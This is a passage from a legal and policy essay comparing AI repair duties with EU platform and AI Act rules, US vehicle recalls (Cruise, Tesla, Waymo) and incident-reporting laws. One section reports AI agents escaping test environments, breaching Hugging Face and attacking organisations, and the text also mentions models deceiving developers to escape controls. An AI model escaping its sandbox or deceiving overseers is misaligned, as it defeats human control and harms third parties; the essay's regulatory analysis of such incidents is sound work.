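A company that assesses its own risks can avoid a repair in two ways. It can leave a product out of the report, as Vergnolle says X did, or it can name a risk and do little about it. The European Commission accuses Meta of the second in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), alleging that the risk of scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram. Some of those advertisements used AI-generated images of public figures. The finding is provisional,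 and Meta can still contest it.

The reports nevertheless produce evidence that a notice rule would not. A company subject to a notice rule can say nobody told it about a danger. Under the Act, leaving an obvious danger out of a report can be a violation, so the company gains less by not looking for dangers. That answers Hamdani's objection to knowledge rules, but only if someone checks the reports. X's omission had no visible consequence until millions of images had appeared.

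### The ban on nudification systems

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned certain systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits providers from selling or launching a system intended to make such material. It also prohibits them from offering a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or someone reports.

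Under the ban, a provider may therefore still develop a model that can draw faces and naked bodies, as long as it has adequate safeguards when it reaches the market. The regulation's introductory notes suggest cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and accepting reports of misuse. Class filters and systemic fixes are both acceptable. The notes treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce such images. A generator that complied with 29 of 43 requests for prohibited images would have great difficulty meeting that standard, especially if its competitors refused them all. It is much less clear whether one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would meet it.

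Companies and public bodies that use a system to make such images also break the ban. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The former pupil who used AI at home to undress the schoolteacher in a photograph would therefore fall under criminal law rather than the ban. Providers of free, open-source systems are not exempt from the ban.

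Unlike a removal duty, the ban applies whether or not the teacher finds a picture. The generator's provider could already be in breach before the pupil uploaded the teacher's photograph. If the teacher reported the picture to the provider, it would have to correct the weakness that let the pupil make it. This is close to the duty to repair that a removal rule lacks. But the ban does not take the picture off the network, so she still needs the removal rule.

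The ban also does not cover all the images in the Grok scandal. It covers realistic images of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, but not pictures that put someone in an ordinary bikini, which made up part of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate. X's filter of 14 January goes further than the new law by covering bikinis.

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* also announces questions to Google, Apple and Meta about how they keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. It quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as calling the removal of content after the harm "not nearly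 enough". The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet have final official guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard.

### New bans or better enforcement

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or only had to enforce the one it had. For Grok inside X, the case for enforcement is stronger. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the feature before launch and reduce its risks, including harms that are not illegal, so it could cover bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the ban was missing from the Commission's proposal of November 2025 and first appeared in the member states' negotiating position in March 2026. The EU proposed, adopted and applied the ban in less time than the Commission has spent investigating Grok.

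The new ban does more for victims of smaller services. A nudification app with 200,000 users is far below the 45 million threshold, so it has no duty to assess systemic risks. The same may be true of an image generator that a company offers separately from its social network. Before the ban, European law relied largely on action against individual images and users for these tools.

Some digital rights groups are sceptical of the new provisions. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) describes them as "purported to address real harms" and criticises the same law for delaying safeguards on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

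The new ban also depends partly on the older system. According to the regulation's notes, the first place to examine an AI tool that is part of a very large platform is the platform's risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit. The AI Office can still investigate the tool directly, but for Grok on X, the Commission would normally start with X's own risk reports. It has not yet decided whether X was entitled to leave Grok out of them.

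## Product recalls: what vehicle software shows about duties triggered by a known defect

Under the European ban on nudification systems, a provider is expected to correct misuse that someone reports. American vehicle law has a much older duty to repair. In 1966 Congress required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects, and in 1974 it required them to fix those defects free of charge. The carmaker must repair every affected vehicle, including those whose owners never complained. Many cars now receive repairs as software updates, so recalls offer some evidence of whether a company that must repair a whole fleet fixes the cause of a fault or corrects it only in the situation where someone noticed it.

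### The duty, step by step

A defect can lie in a vehicle's "performance, construction, a component, or material". It is a safety defect if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, injury or death. In a 1975 case about General Motors (GM) wheels that broke on pickup trucks, a federal appeals court ruled that the government must show a significant number of failures in normal use, but not why the part fails. Normal use includes misuse the maker could foresee, such as overloading. Google's defence against Starbuck, that he misused its tools, would therefore not help a carmaker if the misuse was predictable.

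The duty begins when the maker learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. Federal courts held in the 1980s that constructive knowledge is enough, so the duty also begins when the maker should have reached that decision. A company therefore cannot avoid the duty simply by never deciding.

The maker then has five working days to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report gives the number of vehicles, the defect, the events that led to the decision and the planned remedy. A maker that has no remedy yet must still report and add the remedy later. The maker must also write to owners, normally within 60 days, and repair or replace the vehicle or refund the price. The remedy is free for vehicles up to 15 years old.

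The maker reports every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired, and NHTSA can open an inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the remedy works. If the remedy is inadequate, NHTSA can order the maker to do more. In the cost model, a maker whose fix fails can therefore have to pay for a second repair of the whole fleet. Takedown rules have no equivalent of these follow-up steps.

Makers of other consumer products have less time. They must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard. If the information is unclear, the company normally has up to ten working days to investigate first. A kettle maker with several credible reports of electric shocks may therefore have to report before its engineers have found the faulty wire. Reporting does not automatically lead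 to a recall, and the commission usually negotiates recalls with the company.

Under both laws, one complaint can be evidence about a whole class of products. In October 2025 NHTSA learned that a driverless taxi run by Waymo had passed a stopped school bus. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high" and opened an investigation. A host that receives a takedown notice about one file has no duty to infer that it is likely to have similar files.

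### GM's ignition switch

GM's handling of a faulty ignition switch shows how a company can avoid acting on what its own staff know. The switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. This stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags.

GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2004. They considered several repairs in 2005 and rejected them, partly because of cost. Instead, GM told dealers to respond to complaints by advising customers to take heavy items off their key rings and offering them an insert that made the key less likely to turn. Fewer than 500 customers received the insert. This was a narrow fix for people who complained, while the same switch stayed in hundreds of thousands of other cars.

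In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number, so GM's investigators later could not see why airbags failed to deploy in crashes of older cars but not newer ones. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to examine the failure, found that staff had classified the stalling as a matter of customer convenience because they did not realise that the fault also disabled the airbags. Yet a Wisconsin state trooper had linked the switch to the airbags in a 2007 crash report.

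GM began the recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to about 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM admitted missing the five-day deadline and paid $35 million, then the maximum civil penalty. It later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Prosecutors in that case said that some staff had understood the danger by spring 2012.

The law already treated GM as knowing what it should have worked out. That helped the government punish the company afterwards, but it did not make the engineers who knew about the stalling talk to those investigating the airbags.

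### Why early warnings were not enough

Congress had tried to solve this problem before the Cobalt went on sale. After Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles and killed many people, the TREAD Act of 2000 required makers to send NHTSA regular data even if they had not found a defect. Under the resulting early-warning rules, large carmakers report claims of death and injury each quarter, along with counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from dealers and staff.

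GM sent this data, and in 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to deploy in the Cobalt and a related car. A panel of colleagues saw no clear trend and turned down the proposal. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify the data it received and that its staff had not fully understood how the airbags worked. The rules also divided reports into about two dozen broad categories, so complaints about one switch could appear under the engine, the electrical system or the airbags.

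Early-warning reports are also incomplete, because makers report a death or injury only if someone makes a claim or sends a notice that blames the vehicle. Since 2021, a separate federal order has required companies to report individual crashes involving automated driving. In NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, early-warning claims covered only 3 of the 13 fatal crashes, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Reports under the newer order or in the media covered 9, with some overlap.

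### What remote updates change

A conventional recall depends on owners taking their cars to a dealer, and it often leaves a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired. Tesla had updated 98 per cent of the two million cars in its Autopilot recall by the end of 2024 and almost 99 per cent a year later, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Waymo owns its cars, so it can update all of them without having to contact individual owners.

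Remote updates make a systemic fix much cheaper to install, but they also make a narrower repair possible. A stronger ignition switch works on any road and with any key ring. A software update can reach every car, but the company may have designed it for only one kind of road, obstacle or manoeuvre. The company can then truthfully report that it has repaired the whole fleet, although the cars may still fail in a slightly different situation.

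Updates can also hide defects from the public, because a company can repair a fault without announcing a recall. NHTSA asked Tesla about this in 2021, after an update that helped Autopilot recognise the lights of emergency vehicles. After schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents involving Waymo vehicles and their buses, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall.

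The main recalls of automated driving software since 2023 had mixed results.

| Recall | Vehicles | Stated defect | Remedy | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Car may try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still | Software | Cruise never resumed driverless rides |
| Tesla, December 2023 | 2,031,220 | Autopilot's controls may not prevent misuse by drivers | Software: stronger warnings and checks | 20 crashes in updated cars; NHTSA opened an inquiry |
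| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Car may misjudge how a towed vehicle will move | Software | No later recall for the same fault |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Car may hit a pole | Software and maps | Recall over gates and chains the next year |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Car may hit gates and chains | Software | NHTSA closed its inquiry in July 2025 |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Car may set off again while a school bus is still showing its stop signals | Software | More incidents; NHTSA opened an inquiry |
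| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane | Limits on where and when cars drive | Waymo had no final remedy when it filed |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Car may enter freeway construction zones | Software and operating changes | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may drive in closed freeway lanes | None yet; no freeway driving | Too recent to judge |
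| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Car may not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software | Too recent to judge |

### Cruise: a repair that had no test

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible.

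Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month and changed how they respond to a collision. The update applied to other crashes in which a car should stay where it is, not just to a repeat of this unusual accident. But it is impossible to know how well the update would have worked. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless rides nationwide, and GM ended its funding for the service in December 2024.

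Even with a working fleet, testing the repair would have taken a long time. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would have to go 15 to 150 weeks without such a collision before an observer could be 95 per cent confident that the rate had fallen.

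### Tesla: new warnings, same capabilities

NHTSA analysed 956 crashes of Tesla cars and found 467 relevant to its Autopilot investigation. In 211 of these, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit with less force. Another 145 cars left the road where grip was poor, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA attributed the pattern to Autopilot doing enough of the driving to make people trust it while doing too little to keep them attentive.

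Tesla chose to strengthen its demands on drivers rather than reduce this mismatch by limiting where Autopilot worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes, which included larger alerts, closer monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on, and a one-week suspension for repeated inattention. Tesla also let drivers choose to start Autopilot with one pull of a lever. With this setting, overriding the steering also turns off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.

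These changes altered the product's design, so they count as a systemic fix, but there are reasons to doubt its strength. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query because 20 cars with the new software had crashed, and the crashes included all three types from the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) also reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In a preliminary test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA could not detect that the update had changed when the warnings began.

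Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because the crash rate may still have fallen. To find out, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each week with and without the new software.

Tesla had meanwhile released separate updates to reduce skidding on wet roads and high-speed collisions in turning lanes. These may have dealt with some causes of the crashes more directly than the recall did. Because Tesla left them out of the recall, it did not have to describe a defect or report how many cars had received them. NHTSA asked Tesla why it had left them out, and what reduction in crashes it had expected and achieved.

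### Waymo: from towed trucks to school buses

Waymo's first recall addressed a narrow flaw in how its software predicted the movement of towed vehicles. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. Waymo corrected the software, and no later recall has concerned towed vehicles.

Waymo's next two recalls suggest a narrower approach, in which it repaired a broader problem one type of object at a time. After a car hit a telephone pole in an alley in May 2024, Waymo made its software treat poles as more dangerous to hit and added the hard edges of such roads to its maps. A year later it announced a recall over collisions with gates and chains, a problem it had already corrected with a software release in November 2024. The two faults may have had different causes inside the software, but to a passenger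 both look like a tendency to hit narrow fixed objects.

Waymo did identify a cause for the school bus problem. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), software that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025 changed how the cars predict what others will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's update gave staying stopped priority over keeping out of the way, and included other improvements to how the cars drive around school buses.

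Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the update reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company's safety board did not decide to hold a recall until 2 December, after considering how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The five-day deadline ran from that decision, unless Waymo should have made it earlier. The 24-hour rule for consumer products, which depends on the information a company has, might have required a report in October. The difference mattered little for safety here, because Waymo installed the fix before it filed and NHTSA was already investigating.

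The update did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, says it is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, two months after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update.

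Waymo replies that it has had no citation over a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Later software may have solved the problem, but a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Waymo recorded its first known case through internal monitoring, and that case led to no citation. The later incidents may also have had a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, since a harm with several causes can recur after a company repairs one of them.

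### Waymo: floods and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after this one event. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy, applied the same day, that kept Waymo's cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The restriction did not make the cars better at judging water. It works like a class filter, and it also prevents some safe journeys. Waymo was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

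In the freeway recalls, a fault returned after several repairs. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much weight to other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone. It restricted freeway driving again.

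This time, Waymo's repair covered more than the reported closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes updates that helped cars recognise construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and slowed a car that might be in one. Remote staff could also help more. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all 3,871 vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

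Waymo cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt. The June update did not remove the fault, and an outsider cannot tell whether it reduced the rate of these incidents without knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

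California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways that month, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and, on 19 November, filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles without a software remedy. Waymo withdrew because of the state's power over permits, rather than the recall duty. A recall gives a maker time to develop a repair and doesn't automatically take vehicles off the road in the meantime.

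The other recall Waymo filed that day followed a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed an update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It is not yet known whether the update covers other ways of losing sight of an officer.

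### How far the comparison goes

Recalls have led to broader repairs than takedown notices usually do. Waymo changed its whole fleet after an incident on one flooded road, while OpenAI blocked individual names after complaints about false accusations. The legal duty explains part of the difference, but Waymo also had strong reasons to make repairs anyway, because it could lose passengers or a permit after another accident. It often repaired its cars before deciding to issue a recall.

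The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger. Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and a company that monitors every journey will find faults that another might miss. If recalls damaged its reputation too much, the company would have an incentive to avoid learning about faults, just as it can under notice rules.

Most of these driving systems are also not generative AI. They choose a path for a car, and investigators can compare that path with a closed lane or a stopped bus. A chatbot's false accusations are harder to detect. Recall law covers only physical risk, so it would not cover harm to the schoolteacher's reputation.

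NHTSA can also count crashes, demand mileage figures and test a car before and after an update. No American regulator has a comparable count of the people whom chatbots falsely accuse, or of how often users ask about those people. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company could calculate whether a fault had become less common after a chatbot provider announced a repair.

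## Duties to report and correct faults in AI models

Several newer laws require AI companies to report serious incidents, sometimes to look for the cause, and less often to correct it. These duties are parts of a vehicle recall, but no law yet creates a full equivalent for generative AI.

A recall would also work differently for a model. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. If people have downloaded the model, the provider can publish a corrected version but cannot retrieve the old copies, as Google found with Gemma.

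### High-risk systems in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places its strongest repair duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or controls a safety function in a medical device. Under *Article 20*, a provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the provider becomes aware that the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

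"Reason to consider" is close to constructive knowledge, so a provider probably could not avoid the duty by leaving complaints unread. But the duty depends on a breach of the Act, which a single error does not prove. Suppose a school's recruitment software invents an embezzlement conviction for the schoolteacher. The Act requires only an appropriate level of accuracy from such software, so its provider could argue that one false result in many thousands does not breach it. If a general-purpose chatbot made the same accusation in reply to a neighbour's question, Article 20 would normally not apply.

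A second duty, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

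Takedown rules have no such safeguard for evidence. A host that deletes a file within an hour has done what the law requires, but a provider that hurriedly retrains a model may make it impossible to establish what went wrong. Article 73 still allows a fast repair, because the provider only has to inform the authorities first.

Neither duty is in force yet. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

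### Serious incidents involving the most capable models

Different rules already apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows that providers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, including their sources. Providers must also report serious incidents "and possible corrective measures to address them". The article sets no deadline in days and does not mention root causes.

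A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out when providers must report serious incidents and what they must include. A provider that does not sign the Code has to show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. A signatory must send its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The signatory must then add information at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

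The final report must include a root-cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including users' inputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must also report related patterns, such as near misses. No takedown rule requires a comparable analysis or comparable reporting of patterns.

The requirement has two weaknesses. The final report is due 60 days after the company resolves the incident, so the deadline for the analysis depends on how quickly the company works. A company that learned of an incident on 1 March and resolved it on 1 September would have until 31 October. The analysis could also stop at the last safeguard that failed. If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself, the company might report that its filter had missed an unusual phrase, and improve the filter. That would be true but would not explain why the model wrote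 the answer, so the Commission's AI Office would have to insist on a deeper analysis.

It is also unclear whether an invented conviction is a reportable incident. The teacher could argue that it is, because European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and protects a fundamental right. If so, the cost model's chatbot, which harms 10,000 people a year, would produce about 27 reportable incidents a day. A regulator would probably interpret the term more narrowly, or accept combined reports, which the Code allows for similar incidents that occur close together.

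Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing to a recall power. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate", and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make any safeguards promised there binding. It can act without a victim's complaint. Article 93 does not require anyone to find the cause of the fault, since a withdrawn model causes no further harm whether or not the provider understands what went wrong. The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026.

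The Act also lets companies that build products on someone else's model complain to the European Commission that the model's provider has broken its duties, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. A travel agency whose chatbot keeps failing could therefore bring the problem to a regulator with power over the provider. This partly addresses the gap that Tsoy describes between the firm that bears the cost of an accident and the firm that can repair the model.

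### California and New York

The American state laws mainly require developers to report incidents to the government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

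Few of the harms that people report to chatbot companies would qualify under the law. It covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's parameters, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one event. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls is covered too if the deception materially increases such a risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed the bill so that some categories require actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

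The report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The developer does not have to identify a cause or propose a repair. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation can cost at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

SB 53 could indirectly require developers to repair faults. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can penalise them for not following it. A developer whose framework promised to investigate the root cause of every such incident would therefore have to do so. But developers write their own frameworks, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to keep such promises vague.

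The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* dates the Act's final amendment to 27 March 2026. The Act copies most of California's definitions and its requirement for a brief report, but sets a deadline of 72 hours. This period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore gains little by postponing its formal decision, as Waymo's safety board could arguably do under the vehicle rules. The penalty can be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher penalty applies to repeated breaches of the Act, such as a second failure to report, rather than to a repetition of the harm.

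| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | What the company must do | Must it look for a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | Immediately | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | Yes, if the system presents a risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Report, investigate and correct | Yes |
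| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Report the incident and its response | Yes, by the final report |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report | No |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Report | No |

Outsiders will learn little from the incident reports that companies file with the states. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027, and New York will do so from 2028. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and details of a dangerous flaw could help attackers. But secrecy also prevents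 researchers from checking whether a reported incident has happened again.

### The European inquiries into escaped agents

The first test of the European rules concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

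Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report. The Commission's first requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. That question concerns the cause of the incidents, and neither company could answer it by showing that it had closed the particular gap its agent used.

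Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and both breaches happened during tests. However, Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and signatories of the Code promise to manage risk throughout a model's life. The Commission's case would be stronger if the agents ran on models already on sale, or if it could show that the companies' general risk assessments were inadequate.

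SB 53 would require the developer to report such a breach only if it injured someone or caused enormous damage, or if the model had deceived the developer and materially increased a catastrophic risk.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any of these laws, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was the most forceful government action against a released model. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

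In effect this resembled a recall, or at least an order to stop selling, because it removed whole models from use and did not depend on anyone reporting a particular output. But export-control law serves national security and foreign policy. It lets the government require a licence before a company transfers sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that cannot reliably tell which users these rules cover may have to switch the model off for everyone.

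The government can use this power without proving a defect, and the company need not diagnose or repair one. The models' return therefore does not show that they had a fault or that Anthropic fixed it. Export decisions also usually leave much less of a public record than vehicle recalls, so other developers have little to learn from. The power is poorly suited to the schoolteacher's problem too, because a false accusation against one person is not a matter of national security.

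### Software under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will put more direct financial pressure on providers. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict and does not depend on notice.

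Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A provider that learns of a dangerous fault and leaves it in place therefore cannot rely on how the model behaved at release. If it blocks only the output named in a complaint, it would still be exposed to a claim from the next person the fault harms.

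Evidence is often the hardest part of a case about AI. Under the directive, once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between defect and harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. In the cost model, strict liability made the $1 million systemic fix worthwhile only if more than 6.25 per cent of victims recovered their losses. Easier proof could raise the share of victims who recover above that level.

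The root-cause analyses that companies write under the Code of Practice could become valuable evidence in these cases. An honest analysis would be more useful to victims but riskier for the company that writes it, so lawyers may keep the documents brief.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss. The parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot could claim under it, but the schoolteacher could not, unless the accusation had caused her medically recognised psychological harm. Providers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict it. This defence should be weak for hallucination, because every provider knows about it, even if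 none can eliminate it.

Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version or an update appears later, which gives some protection to a company that improves its model. However, a court may take a recall into account, so the directive does not exclude evidence of repairs as broadly as the American Rule 407 does.

### Duties after a sale in American law

American courts have developed more limited duties for products already in customers' hands. The standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which is influential but binds no court. Under section 10, a seller must warn customers after a sale if a reasonable person would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can give them a warning they could act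 on, and on whether the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A chatbot provider can reach its users more easily than a kettle maker can. But users learn nothing new from a general notice that AI makes mistakes, and a warning about a specific fault does not remove it. If the provider warned users that the chatbot often confuses people who share a name, one employer might check the teacher's supposed conviction before rejecting her, but another might not.

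Section 11 recognises a duty to recall only when a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or when the seller has volunteered to carry one out. A seller that volunteers must use reasonable care. The drafters worried that manufacturers would face enormous costs if every safety improvement created a duty to recall older products. They also thought regulators were better placed than juries to weigh those costs.

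These reasons remain strong for downloaded models but are less persuasive for a model on the provider's own servers. The provider does not have to trace millions of products it has already sold, and it supplies the service again each time someone asks a question. A court could therefore treat an answer given after the fault came to light as a new use of a defective design, without relying on a duty to recall. Section 11 may also discourage voluntary recalls, because a company that had no duty to recall can become liable if it starts a recall and does it badly.

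### Reports from outside researchers

Complaints usually describe what happened to one person. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI that borrows from software security. Researchers would use a standard form that makes a flaw easier to reproduce and assess. Providers would run disclosure programmes covering a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared body would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, because the same technique can often defeat several providers' safeguards.

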